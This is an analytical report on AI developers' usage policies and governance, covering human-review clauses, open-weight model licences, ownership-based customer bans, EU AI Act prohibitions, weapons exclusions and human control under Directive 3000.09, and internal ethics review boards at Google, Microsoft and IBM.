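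OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include credit, employment, education, migration and critical infrastructure. The clause does not require the reviewer to have any particular qualification or the customer to inform the person affected. OpenAI separately requires anyone who offers an AI tool for tailored advice that needs a licence to involve a licensed professional.

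Human review only helps if the reviewer really considers the case. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security partnerships that people may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. It says it will look at whether the human's judgment is real, as well as whether a human is "nominally in the loop". The same concern applies to a bank clerk who has to approve three hundred loan recommendations in a morning, because a developer that sees only the prompts cannot tell how long the clerk spent on each.

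Conditional permission also lets a developer sell into a field that it considers dangerous. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare while its terms classed health care as high-risk. Davidson and colleagues see this as a strategic shift towards commercialising a field that Anthropic treats with caution. That description is fair, but the launch was compatible with the terms, since Anthropic had never banned medical use and its conditions still applied. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health the same month was harder to reconcile with its terms, which stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI reported at the launch that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

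#### References to the law

The last drafting form refers customers to the law. Anthropic ends its section on illegal activity by forbidding them to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", and Google's policy opens with a similar rule. A clause like this covers offences that the drafters did not think of and laws passed later, but it also covers bad laws. Read literally, it forbids a dissident to use Claude to write a pamphlet that the local censor has banned. Anthropic would presumably not want to enforce the clause against the dissident, since the same policy forbids customers to pick out content for a government to censor.

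Restrictions that depend on the law are weakest when the customer is a government, which can often change the law or rely on its own lawyers' reading of it. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its ban on illegal activity included war crimes, torture and "mass domestic surveillance". But if a legislature authorised the bulk analysis of residents' messages, a ban on illegal activity would no longer cover it.

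OpenAI has since made its policy less dependent on this argument. The 20 November version refers to its national security principles, under which the company will not support mass domestic surveillance. The principles define such surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. A programme with legal authority and a few constraints could fall outside that part of the definition, although it might still break OpenAI's other rules against retaliating for the lawful exercise of rights or using inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage people.

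### Models that anyone can download

All of these policies are written for customers who reach the model through the developer's service or an authorised reseller. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. These developers therefore have to distribute any usage policy with the files.

The model cards published alongside open-weight models' files often don't mention a usage policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, as of 11 January 2026. They checked the cards, which describe the models, for safety information, licences and usage policies. Almost every model had a card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%)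 referred to a usage policy.

One reason is that about 61% of the models carried permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use the files for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that forbid use in particular fields. A developer that wants to forbid use for weapons or surveillance therefore has to write its own licence, as Meta did for Llama, or publish a separate policy, as Google did for its Gemma models.

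Alibaba has taken a third approach with its Qwen models. It announced a usage policy in 2025 but released most of the models under Apache 2.0, and neither the licences nor the model cards mention the policy. Chae and colleagues therefore left Qwen out of their count of models with policies. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, and including it would have nearly doubled the count. Leaving it out still seems right for their purpose, because someone who downloads Qwen and reads everything that comes with it will find no sign that Alibaba objects to any use, and it is doubtful that a court would enforce such a policy.

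### Refusing a customer instead of a use

A developer can also refuse customers because of where they are based or who owns them. Anthropic has long limited its services to a list of supported countries, which does not include China. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Anthropic then extended the exclusion to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, no matter where the organisation operates.

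Anthropic argued that the law in authoritarian countries can force companies controlled from those countries to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when the companies operate abroad. It also feared that these companies would use its models for military purposes or to train rival models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers.

The ownership rule applies regardless of what the customer wants to do. A toy company in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company cannot use Claude to write its catalogue, while a locally owned competitor can. The rule is therefore bound to block many harmless uses, but ownership is easier to check than a customer's intentions. The rule does not cover a company whose Chinese parent holds 49%, and a banned company can try to buy access through someone else. Anthropic's current policy addresses such indirect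 access by forbidding customers to provide access in violation of its regional rules or to resell Claude through unauthorised services.

OpenAI uses no numerical threshold to judge government customers. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, but being an ally is not enough. OpenAI also considers how far a government respects human rights and submits to oversight, and it may narrow or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from its principles. This lets OpenAI consider more than which country is buying, but it makes decisions much harder for customers to predict.

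OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations, according to the change log of its usage policies. By November 2025, however, its terms required prior approval for national security and intelligence uses. The current policy also requires approval for law enforcement uses and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models.

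Some bans protect the developer's business as well as the public. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models to train substitutes for them, on the grounds that a copied model may acquire dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban covers alternatives to OpenAI's products even if they have strong safeguards. Anthropic also prohibits training on Claude's outputs without its authorisation.

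### Where the law already forbids a use

Where a law bans an application, a developer's policy can add to the ban but cannot loosen it. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which has prohibited a list of practices since February 2025. Companies that break these prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes:

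- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as their race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
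- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

The American companies' policies contain much of this too. OpenAI forbids predicting whether people will commit crimes "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". It also bans inferring emotions in "workplace and educational settings", with the same medical and safety exception. Anthropic's rule on biometric categories mentions trade union membership, which is a standard item in European data protection law and one that an American company would be unlikely to include independently. The two companies apparently took the wording from the Act and applied it to customers everywhere, so a school in Texas that uses their models is subject to a version of a European rule.

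Some developers' policies are stricter in places than the EU AI Act. The Act lets police with the required authorisation use real-time face recognition to look for a kidnapped child, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find a suspect in certain serious crimes. OpenAI's written prohibition has no such exceptions. The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, while Anthropic bans it in any setting, except for medical and safety uses. Davidson and colleagues worry about the effect on science, since psychologists and social scientists often need to infer emotions or traits from what people write. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

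The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. If an army lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But an intelligence service can scrape faces from the internet for its own database without breaching the Act. Armed forces remain subject to the law of war, and security agencies to their national laws and constitutions, but developers cannot cite the Act as a ground for refusing them.

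## Where does a weapons exclusion draw its line?

The EU's AI Act leaves armed forces alone, so a developer that wants to stay out of weapons work has to decide for itself what counts as a weapon. Armies buy translation and payroll software as well as missiles, and a "no weapons" clause can exclude all of this or very little of it. Exclusions differ mainly in how many of these five kinds of work they cover:

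- **Weapons of mass destruction:** biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Design of conventional weapons:** for example, shaping a warhead or writing a missile's guidance software.
- **Fully autonomous weapons:** weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.
- **Support for targeting by humans:** finding, identifying or ranking targets for a person who then decides.
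- **Other military work:** logistics, translation, recruitment, medicine and the like.

Developers widely exclude weapons of mass destruction. A policy that bans illegal activity covers biological and chemical weapons even if it doesn't mention weapons, because treaties and national laws forbid them almost everywhere. Nuclear weapons are harder to exclude this way, because several governments own them lawfully. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that would forbid the US military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill does not ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand separately proposed such a ban.

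Anthropic and OpenAI forbid ordinary customers from using their models to design conventional weapons, while Google's policy does not mention it. Few developers now object to logistics or translation for an army, although OpenAI and Meta ruled out military work until 2024. Most of the controversy is about fully autonomous weapons and support for targeting. Anthropic treats the two differently. It has refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

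### Purpose, injury and the choice of verb

Google's 2018 weapons clause, since removed, excluded technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. This test is easy to apply to custom work, since a company that writes guidance software for a missile knows what the software is for. It is much harder to apply to a language model that reads intelligence reports inside a system for planning air strikes, because the model's principal purpose is to process text while the system's is to decide what to bomb. The answer depends on which one the reviewer examines. Google also promised to consider the primary purpose of "a technology and application" when judging dual-use technologies, which suggests looking at the whole strike-planning system, but the weapons clause itself mentioned only technologies.

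The clause also covered technologies that "directly facilitate" injury, so a reviewer has to judge how closely a product is connected to the harm. For example, software may label a truck in drone footage, an analyst may pass the label to a commander, and the commander may order a strike that a pilot carries out. If any human decision along the way makes the software's role indirect, hardly anything except a fully autonomous weapon facilitates injury directly. If human decisions never make a product's role indirect, the clause could cover the fuel in the pilot's aircraft. A reviewer could avoid both extremes by asking whether a different output from the product would have led to a different person being hurt, which is true of the label but not of the fuel. Google did not explain in its principles what it meant by "directly".

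The scope of a weapons exclusion also depends on which activities it names. Google promised not to "design or deploy" weapons, and OpenAI's 2024 policy told customers not to "develop or use" them. A ban on development alone would let an air force ask a chatbot which of twenty buildings to hit with missiles it already owns, while a ban on use alone would let the missiles' manufacturer ask the chatbot for help redesigning the warhead. The pledge on autonomous weapons that DeepMind signed in 2018 has neither gap, because it covers development, manufacture, trade and use.

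### Human control and Directive 3000.09

A red line on fully autonomous weapons depends on how much control a human has over the attack. The main American rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the difference is who selects the target. A missile that steers itself towards a ship is therefore semi-autonomous if a sailor chose the ship.

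Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised": the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can step in. Specialists describe this person as "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" has to approve an attack before it happens.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any of them, but it requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some supervised systems are exempt from this review, including those that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people.

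The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's senior review would have little point if every weapon already needed a person to choose its targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had noted that the 2012 version also lacked this requirement and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

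The word "appropriate" has no agreed meaning either. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while planners can study a building for weeks. But a developer that copies the phrase into a contract largely leaves the customer to decide how much judgment is enough.

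Other governments use similar phrases. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Just Security considers "meaningful" as ambiguous as "appropriate", although it sounds firmer.

A weapon's classification also depends on how its owner operates it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. They could plausibly count as autonomous, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. A developer might supply AI for a semi-autonomous drone, and the customer might later remove the approval step. The directive would require a new review if this made the drone an autonomous weapon, but the developer might never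 learn of the change.

The directive also binds only the Pentagon. It does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A developer that relied on the directive to keep humans in control would have no such assurance under a CIA contract.

#### Has the Pentagon revised it?

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

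That deadline fell on 3 September 2026. No new version appears to be public, and the Pentagon's directives website still carries the January 2023 text, so that text remains the best guide to the policy. Trump's memorandum doesn't specify whether the rules on human judgment should become tighter or looser, but it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, as Nguyen and Horowitz note. A developer that sets a stricter standard of human control than the Pentagon's therefore risks losing government contracts.

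Congress may make the standard more precise. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill, which would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang reports that the bill would require operators to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and would require the system to record how it selected targets. NOTUS objects that the bill does not detail what the human judgment would look like. The requirements for the machine are useful, but a weapon could meet all of them even if its operator approved every target without reviewing it.

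### Five hard cases

These tests would all exclude a robot that hunts soldiers by itself and allow translating a lunch menu, but their results differ for much of what armies want to buy from AI companies. The table below applies the tests to five cases, and its last column uses the Pentagon's categories.

| Case | Is injury the principal purpose? | Does it directly facilitate injury? | Is it development or use of a weapon? | How much human control is there? |
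|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling drone video | No, if the aim is observation | Yes, if the labels guide strikes | Usually neither | People decide what to do; the directive does not cover unarmed systems |
| Turning spoken commands into drone movements | Not for the interface; yes for an attack swarm | Yes, if the drones are armed | Development, if built for an armed drone | Semi-autonomous if the commander selects the targets |
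| Ranking a target list | Yes, if the targets are people | Yes, on most readings | Use, at most | A person approves each target |
| Missile defence | No, the purpose is protection | No, since nobody is aboard a missile | Both | Often autonomous with supervision |
| Offensive hacking | Usually not | Only in some attacks, such as on a hospital | Depends on whether code can be a weapon | The directive does not cover it |

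The purpose test and the human-control test conflict most clearly over missile defence and target ranking. A missile defence system may select its targets and fire without waiting for a human, but it destroys incoming missiles and saves the people below. A target-ranking system leaves the decision to an officer, but its output helps determine who dies. A developer that applies the purpose test would build the missile defence system and refuse to rank targets, while one that cares only about human control would do the reverse.

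#### Missile defence

A literal ban on fully autonomous weapons would cover some systems that the Pentagon considers safe enough to exempt from senior review. The Pentagon's reasons for the exemption are similar to those in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors. In close ground combat, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that a machine cannot make that judgment.

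A developer could exempt missile defence from its weapons ban, but it would still need to specify what an exempted system may shoot at, since software that tracks incoming missiles may also be able to track crewed aircraft.

#### Ranking a target list

An officer who approves targets can be as rushed as a clerk who approves loans. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. A real military staff shares the work, but the time pressure remains. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that AI increases the number of possible targets and shortens the time for reviewing them, even when it only shapes "the menu of options" that people see. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics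 warn*).

Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data, reportedly out of date, labelled as a military facility. The strike doesn't prove that AI was at fault, since old data can mislead a human analyst just as easily, but a faster targeting process leaves less time to notice a wrong label.

Refusing all support for targeting could also cost lives. In 2009 Ramos authorised fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was there, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. A clause against any support for targeting would probably rule out that system along with systems that propose people to kill.

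CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating a kill chain run by software as a weapon system in its own right. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, a program that ranks targets could fall under Directive 3000.09 as part of a weapon, even if it never controls a missile. Developers that exclude only autonomous weapons would then have to ask how much of the whole kill chain a human controls.

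#### Spoken commands and drone video

In its drone-swarm contest, from which Google withdrew in February 2026, the Pentagon asked for software that lets commanders direct drones by voice. The Pentagon said the interface would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of autonomous systems. That is close to the direct facilitation that Google used to exclude. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* reports that later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination".

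After Google withdrew, a spokesperson said that AI should not be used for "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". This described Google's limit in terms of human control, rather than purpose and injury as its old clause had. A voice interface seems to meet the new limit because a commander gives every order. But an order such as "search that valley and destroy any tanks you find" leaves the choice of targets to the drones, so a system that correctly translates it for them starts an autonomous attack.

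More specific orders can cause trouble too. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The commander selected the formation, so the attack began as semi-autonomous. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks, or who would be responsible if it broke the law of war.

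Labelling drone video, the task in Project Maven, is a step removed from carrying out an attack. The same software could find flood survivors or a vehicle to bomb, so whether it directly facilitates an attack depends on how the labels are used. Google said that people would review the images its software flagged, which would satisfy a test of human control over attacks. The engineers who protested were mostly worried about what the reviewers would do with those images.

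#### Offensive hacking

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so a program that chooses which computers to attack and breaks into them by itself does not need the directive's senior review. Most hacking also falls outside the purpose and injury tests, because it steals data or disables machines rather than injuring people. The same techniques could injure people if used against a hospital or a water treatment plant, and a developer that supplies a model for finding weaknesses in software may not be able to foresee that use.

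Developers generally put their rules on hacking in a separate part of the usage policy. A developer can therefore let a government hack its adversaries without changing the weapons clause, as Anthropic has done for the Pentagon.

### How the exclusions narrowed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It then removed the broader phrase but still told customers not to develop or use weapons or injure people. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy with principles that were easy to remember and apply. For example, it said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

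The example of defensive computer security supports making an exception, and OpenAI could have allowed that work while keeping the rest of its ban on military use. But it is a weak argument that the new policy is clearer. A ban on military use is fairly easy to apply, because the customer's identity usually shows whether a use is banned. Without the ban, somebody has to decide whether an analyst who uses ChatGPT to summarise reports on enemy positions is "using" a weapon.

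OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril in December 2024 to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to drone attacks. Nobody is aboard a drone, so the work fits a policy against injuring people. It is harder to reconcile with a ban on developing weapons, since a system that shoots down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense. OpenAI in effect interpreted its ban according to what the weapon would destroy and whom it would protect.

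Meta made a similar change in November 2024. Its policy for the Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses, but Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta kept the general prohibition, so permission for military use now depended on which country's military was involved.

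Anthropic narrowed its restrictions in stages. In June 2024 it said selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its prohibitions on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Those terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" throughout.

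The exception for intelligence analysis mattered for weapons because identifying a building as an enemy headquarters is intelligence analysis, whether a diplomat or a bomber squadron reads the result. A developer that permits such analysis probably also permits much of the work that supports targeting, unless the contract also restricts what the customer may do with the analysis.

#### Defending democracies and competing with China

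Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all argued that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. This is a good reason to let a democratic government use a model, but developers still have to decide which uses to allow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and therefore to go to war. This could happen under an elected government too.

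Meta also cited rivalry with China, arguing that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Days earlier, news had broken that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use without Meta's permission. This partly supports Meta's case, because its ban had restrained law-abiding American agencies but not the Chinese researchers. But it also suggests that Meta had helped a rival by publishing the model, and allowing American agencies to use Llama did not take it away from anyone else.

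CEPA makes a more general version of the argument. Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives, while American companies can refuse some defence work. CEPA leaves open whether this puts the United States at a disadvantage or reflects a deliberate choice about how to exercise power.

Countries are already competing over autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, Russia deployed a munition called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. A developer that refuses to help build such weapons may leave its own country's soldiers facing them without an equivalent. But an unreliable weapon is still unreliable if an enemy is willing to use it, and the people it hits by mistake could include the soldiers fighting alongside it. Rivalry is a better argument for missile defence, because a system can protect soldiers without having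 to tell a fighter from a civilian.

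## How does an internal review decide on a project?

Google pulled out of the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. The company has held such reviews since 2018 because its principles alone are rarely enough to decide on a real project. Within six months of publishing the principles, Google had a formal structure for assessing new "projects, products and deals" and had completed more than 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Some of these reviews led Google to modify its research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading software).

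### Google's four steps

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Suppose a supermarket chain wants Google to build a camera system that estimates whether customers are old enough to buy beer.

Intake starts when a team asks for advice, but reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas on their own initiative. They then identify the relevant principles, which for the supermarket would include those on unfair bias and privacy.

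During analysis, the reviewers assess the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms and consult Google's own experts on privacy, security and fairness. They might ask how many shops would use the cameras, whether the system misjudges some ethnic groups more often than others, and how long the shops would keep the pictures. They also look for past decisions on similar projects, such as Google's position on facial recognition.

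The reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision could affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it instead. The supermarket's request would go to the council if Google were also considering estimating ages on its phones and its video service.

In the adjustment step, the reviewers recommend technical tests and ways to reduce the harm, and may consult outside advisers such as human rights experts. They could ask that the system delete each picture immediately and that customers have the option of showing an identity card.

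In Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for a Japanese ministry, the team adjusts its project before the reviewers decide on it. The reviewers can then judge the improved version and still refuse it, whereas if they decided first, they might approve a project before anyone had shown that the harm could be reduced. Google notes in both documents that every review is unique, so the order may well have varied in practice.

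Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022) lists three possible outcomes of a review: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Common conditions were testing the product with people from varied backgrounds and publishing a document that describes the model or its training data. Reviewers can also reach different decisions about different parts of a project. For a text-to-speech system, they decided that the researchers could publish their work with cautionary language and that the technology was acceptable with users' consent, but they warned that releasing the model openly could lead to malicious use.

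The executive council is called the Advanced Technology Review Council. In 2021 it had more than a dozen members, all top executives and engineers, according to *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control*, a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal and based on interviews with the companies' AI ethics chiefs. Under Google's 2022 description, new applications go to the council if they might affect several product areas, so a dangerous project confined to a single product could stay with the ordinary reviewers. The council's role was broader in the 2020 slides, where it also advised on sensitive cases.

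#### Which projects reach the reviewers

In 2022, Google wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch. A team that expects a refusal has little reason to request one, so a voluntary system can miss the projects that most need review. Reviewers also search for new projects themselves, but this helps only if they find those projects.

Google said in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* that it reviewed all generative AI projects, meaning those that produce text, images or other content. It paid particular attention to areas including government work, surveillance, biometrics, finance and employment. It completed more than 500 reviews that year, more than twice as many as the year before.

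These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. If the number of reviews more than doubled to about 500, Google did at most about 250 in 2022. Yet it wrote that year that its reviewers could draw on "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Google may have changed what it counted as a review, for example by leaving out research papers. The totals are a poor guide to how closely it examined each project.

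#### Past decisions as precedent

Google compares its use of past decisions to case law. If reviewers have already turned down a similar project, their colleagues do not have to argue the whole question again, and teams with similar requests are more likely to get the same answer. According to the 2020 slides and the undated summary, a new decision can also become a precedent.

The comparison with courts has limits. Courts usually publish their judgments, so a later party can argue that its case is different, and a higher court can overturn a bad ruling. A Google product team can presumably make such arguments inside the company, but a customer misjudged by the supermarket's cameras cannot.

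A precedent also depends on the rule it applied. Google deleted its exclusions for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so any earlier refusal based on them lost its basis. A reviewer who wanted to reach the same result today would need another reason, such as the balancing test.

### Google Cloud's two committees

Google Cloud set up its own reviews because it often deals with customers who want something built to order. In *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, Frey (2020) described one process for products and another for early-stage deals involving custom work. Frey was then a director in Google Cloud's AI business and later sat on both of its ethics committees. The committee for deals, known internally as Lemonaid, had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers. The second committee, Iced Tea, reviewed services such as a tool that sorted photographs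 by facial expression.

In a product review, the committee assessed a service against each of Google's principles and discussed the risks in live meetings. It could narrow the product, add guidance for customers, change the terms of service or stop the project. For example, Google designed a face recognition service to recognise celebrities rather than people in general.

Because these reviews had already covered the standard products, the deal committee could concentrate on unusual uses of them. It examined deals "well before they are signed", when Google would lose only a possible sale by refusing. After signing, Google may have to finish the work anyway, as it did with Project Maven.

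The deal review did not cover customers who bought a standard product. If the supermarket chain bought an off-the-shelf image model and built the age checks itself, Google would have no custom work to review and would have to rely on its usage policy. This gap has become more important with general-purpose models, because customers can do so much with them without custom work from the developer.

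#### Frey's case against a checklist

Frey tried to write an ethics checklist, a decision tree that would sort projects into acceptable and unacceptable, and concluded that it was impossible. Whether a project is acceptable depends on the technology, the data, the use and the setting, and Frey argued that these combinations may be similar but are "never the same". Frey added that whether a project fits the principles is often subjective and impossible to quantify.

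This is persuasive for the supermarket, where the error rate and the handling of pictures matter more than the fact that the system analyses faces. But Google's principles at the time also ruled out certain uses in advance, and the deal committee moved towards firmer rules as it gained experience. After rejecting several proposals for credit scoring, it decided to decline all such deals until it could resolve its concerns. According to Claims Journal, Frey and a counterpart in sales had both been eager for a broader ruling. Sales staff can plan much more easily with a rule than when a committee judges each deal separately.

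### Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft requires teams to refer a project for review if it meets the company's sensitive-use criteria. Examples include a system that prioritises access to health care, a safety alert system in an industrial workplace, and cameras in public spaces that could restrict people's right to assemble. The criteria also cover foreseeable misuse, so a team cannot avoid review just by describing a harmless purpose.

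Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI works with product teams and the staff who build systems for customers. In 2021 its Sensitive Uses panel included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, and it consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, about a voice-cloning product. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, now lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales.

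Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, or similar kinds of autonomy. Nearly 21% of the custom projects were in health care and life sciences, and 10% were in financial services. The health care and life sciences share comes to roughly 30 projects that year, few enough for specialists to study each one in some depth.

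Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a separate review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automatic system then directs them to the requirements for their product's level of risk. This resembles the checklist that Frey rejected, but it sorts products for review rather than deciding whether Microsoft should build them. One dishonest or inaccurate answer could still subject a risky product to less demanding requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to the process.

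IBM has a single AI Ethics Board. In 2021 it consisted of about 20 department leaders, and its co-chair was Christina Montgomery, then the company's chief privacy officer. The board rules on individual requests. For example, it declined a request for custom face recognition that a client made during the COVID-19 pandemic. The board also discusses technologies that IBM expects to become a problem later. In 2021 these included implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain.

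The department leaders on IBM's panel can probably enforce a refusal, because the people who would have to obey it report to them. But they may also be responsible for the revenue that a refusal would cost. Google Cloud's committees included early-career staff, who have less to lose from a cancelled deal but may find it harder to contradict an executive in the same meeting.

### Decisions at other developers

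OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also judge their own deals and grant their own exceptions. OpenAI's common-law approach to national security partnerships resembles Google's use of precedent.

A published rule at least gives staff something to cite when they object to a deal. xAI's terms did not mention weapons in November 2025, so any employee who wanted to stop a weapons project then could not have cited them.

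### What became of Google's reviewers

Google has reorganised its review teams repeatedly. Its central team, Responsible Innovation, ran the AI Principles reviews. In 2022 Google moved that team into a company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The next year, Google began to merge its AI reviews with its company-wide system for managing other risks. The reviews could then cover more products, but they were also more likely to be treated as one compliance task among many.

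Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team in early 2024. The team had reviewed more than 500 projects the year before, including the Bard chatbot. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, left the team and that 90% of its members moved to trust and safety, a group within the global affairs division. The change made some employees doubt whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

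In *Building for our AI future*, published that April, Google said it was investing more in AI testing within trust and safety, and moving other responsibility teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google argued that these changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer. The changes may have improved testing, but testing mostly shows how to make a product safer. Somebody still has to ask whether Google should build the product at all, which was part of the old team's job.

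Google's current review arrangements mostly concern launches. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum at DeepMind that approves model releases, as well as expert risk reviews and several other forums for applications. Another council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Google does not name the Advanced Technology Review Council in this description, but it could be one of the unnamed forums.

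A launch review may not cover a deal like the classified Pentagon agreement, because a customer can use an existing model for a new purpose without any launch. But Google says it reviews its military contracts, so it has some process for deals.

#### The move to global affairs

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and message board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the team has roughly 90 people and that the move, part of a wider reorganisation, would happen in early September.

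The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared they would lose access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main model, and no longer know which questions to research. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would suffer and said that bringing its responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

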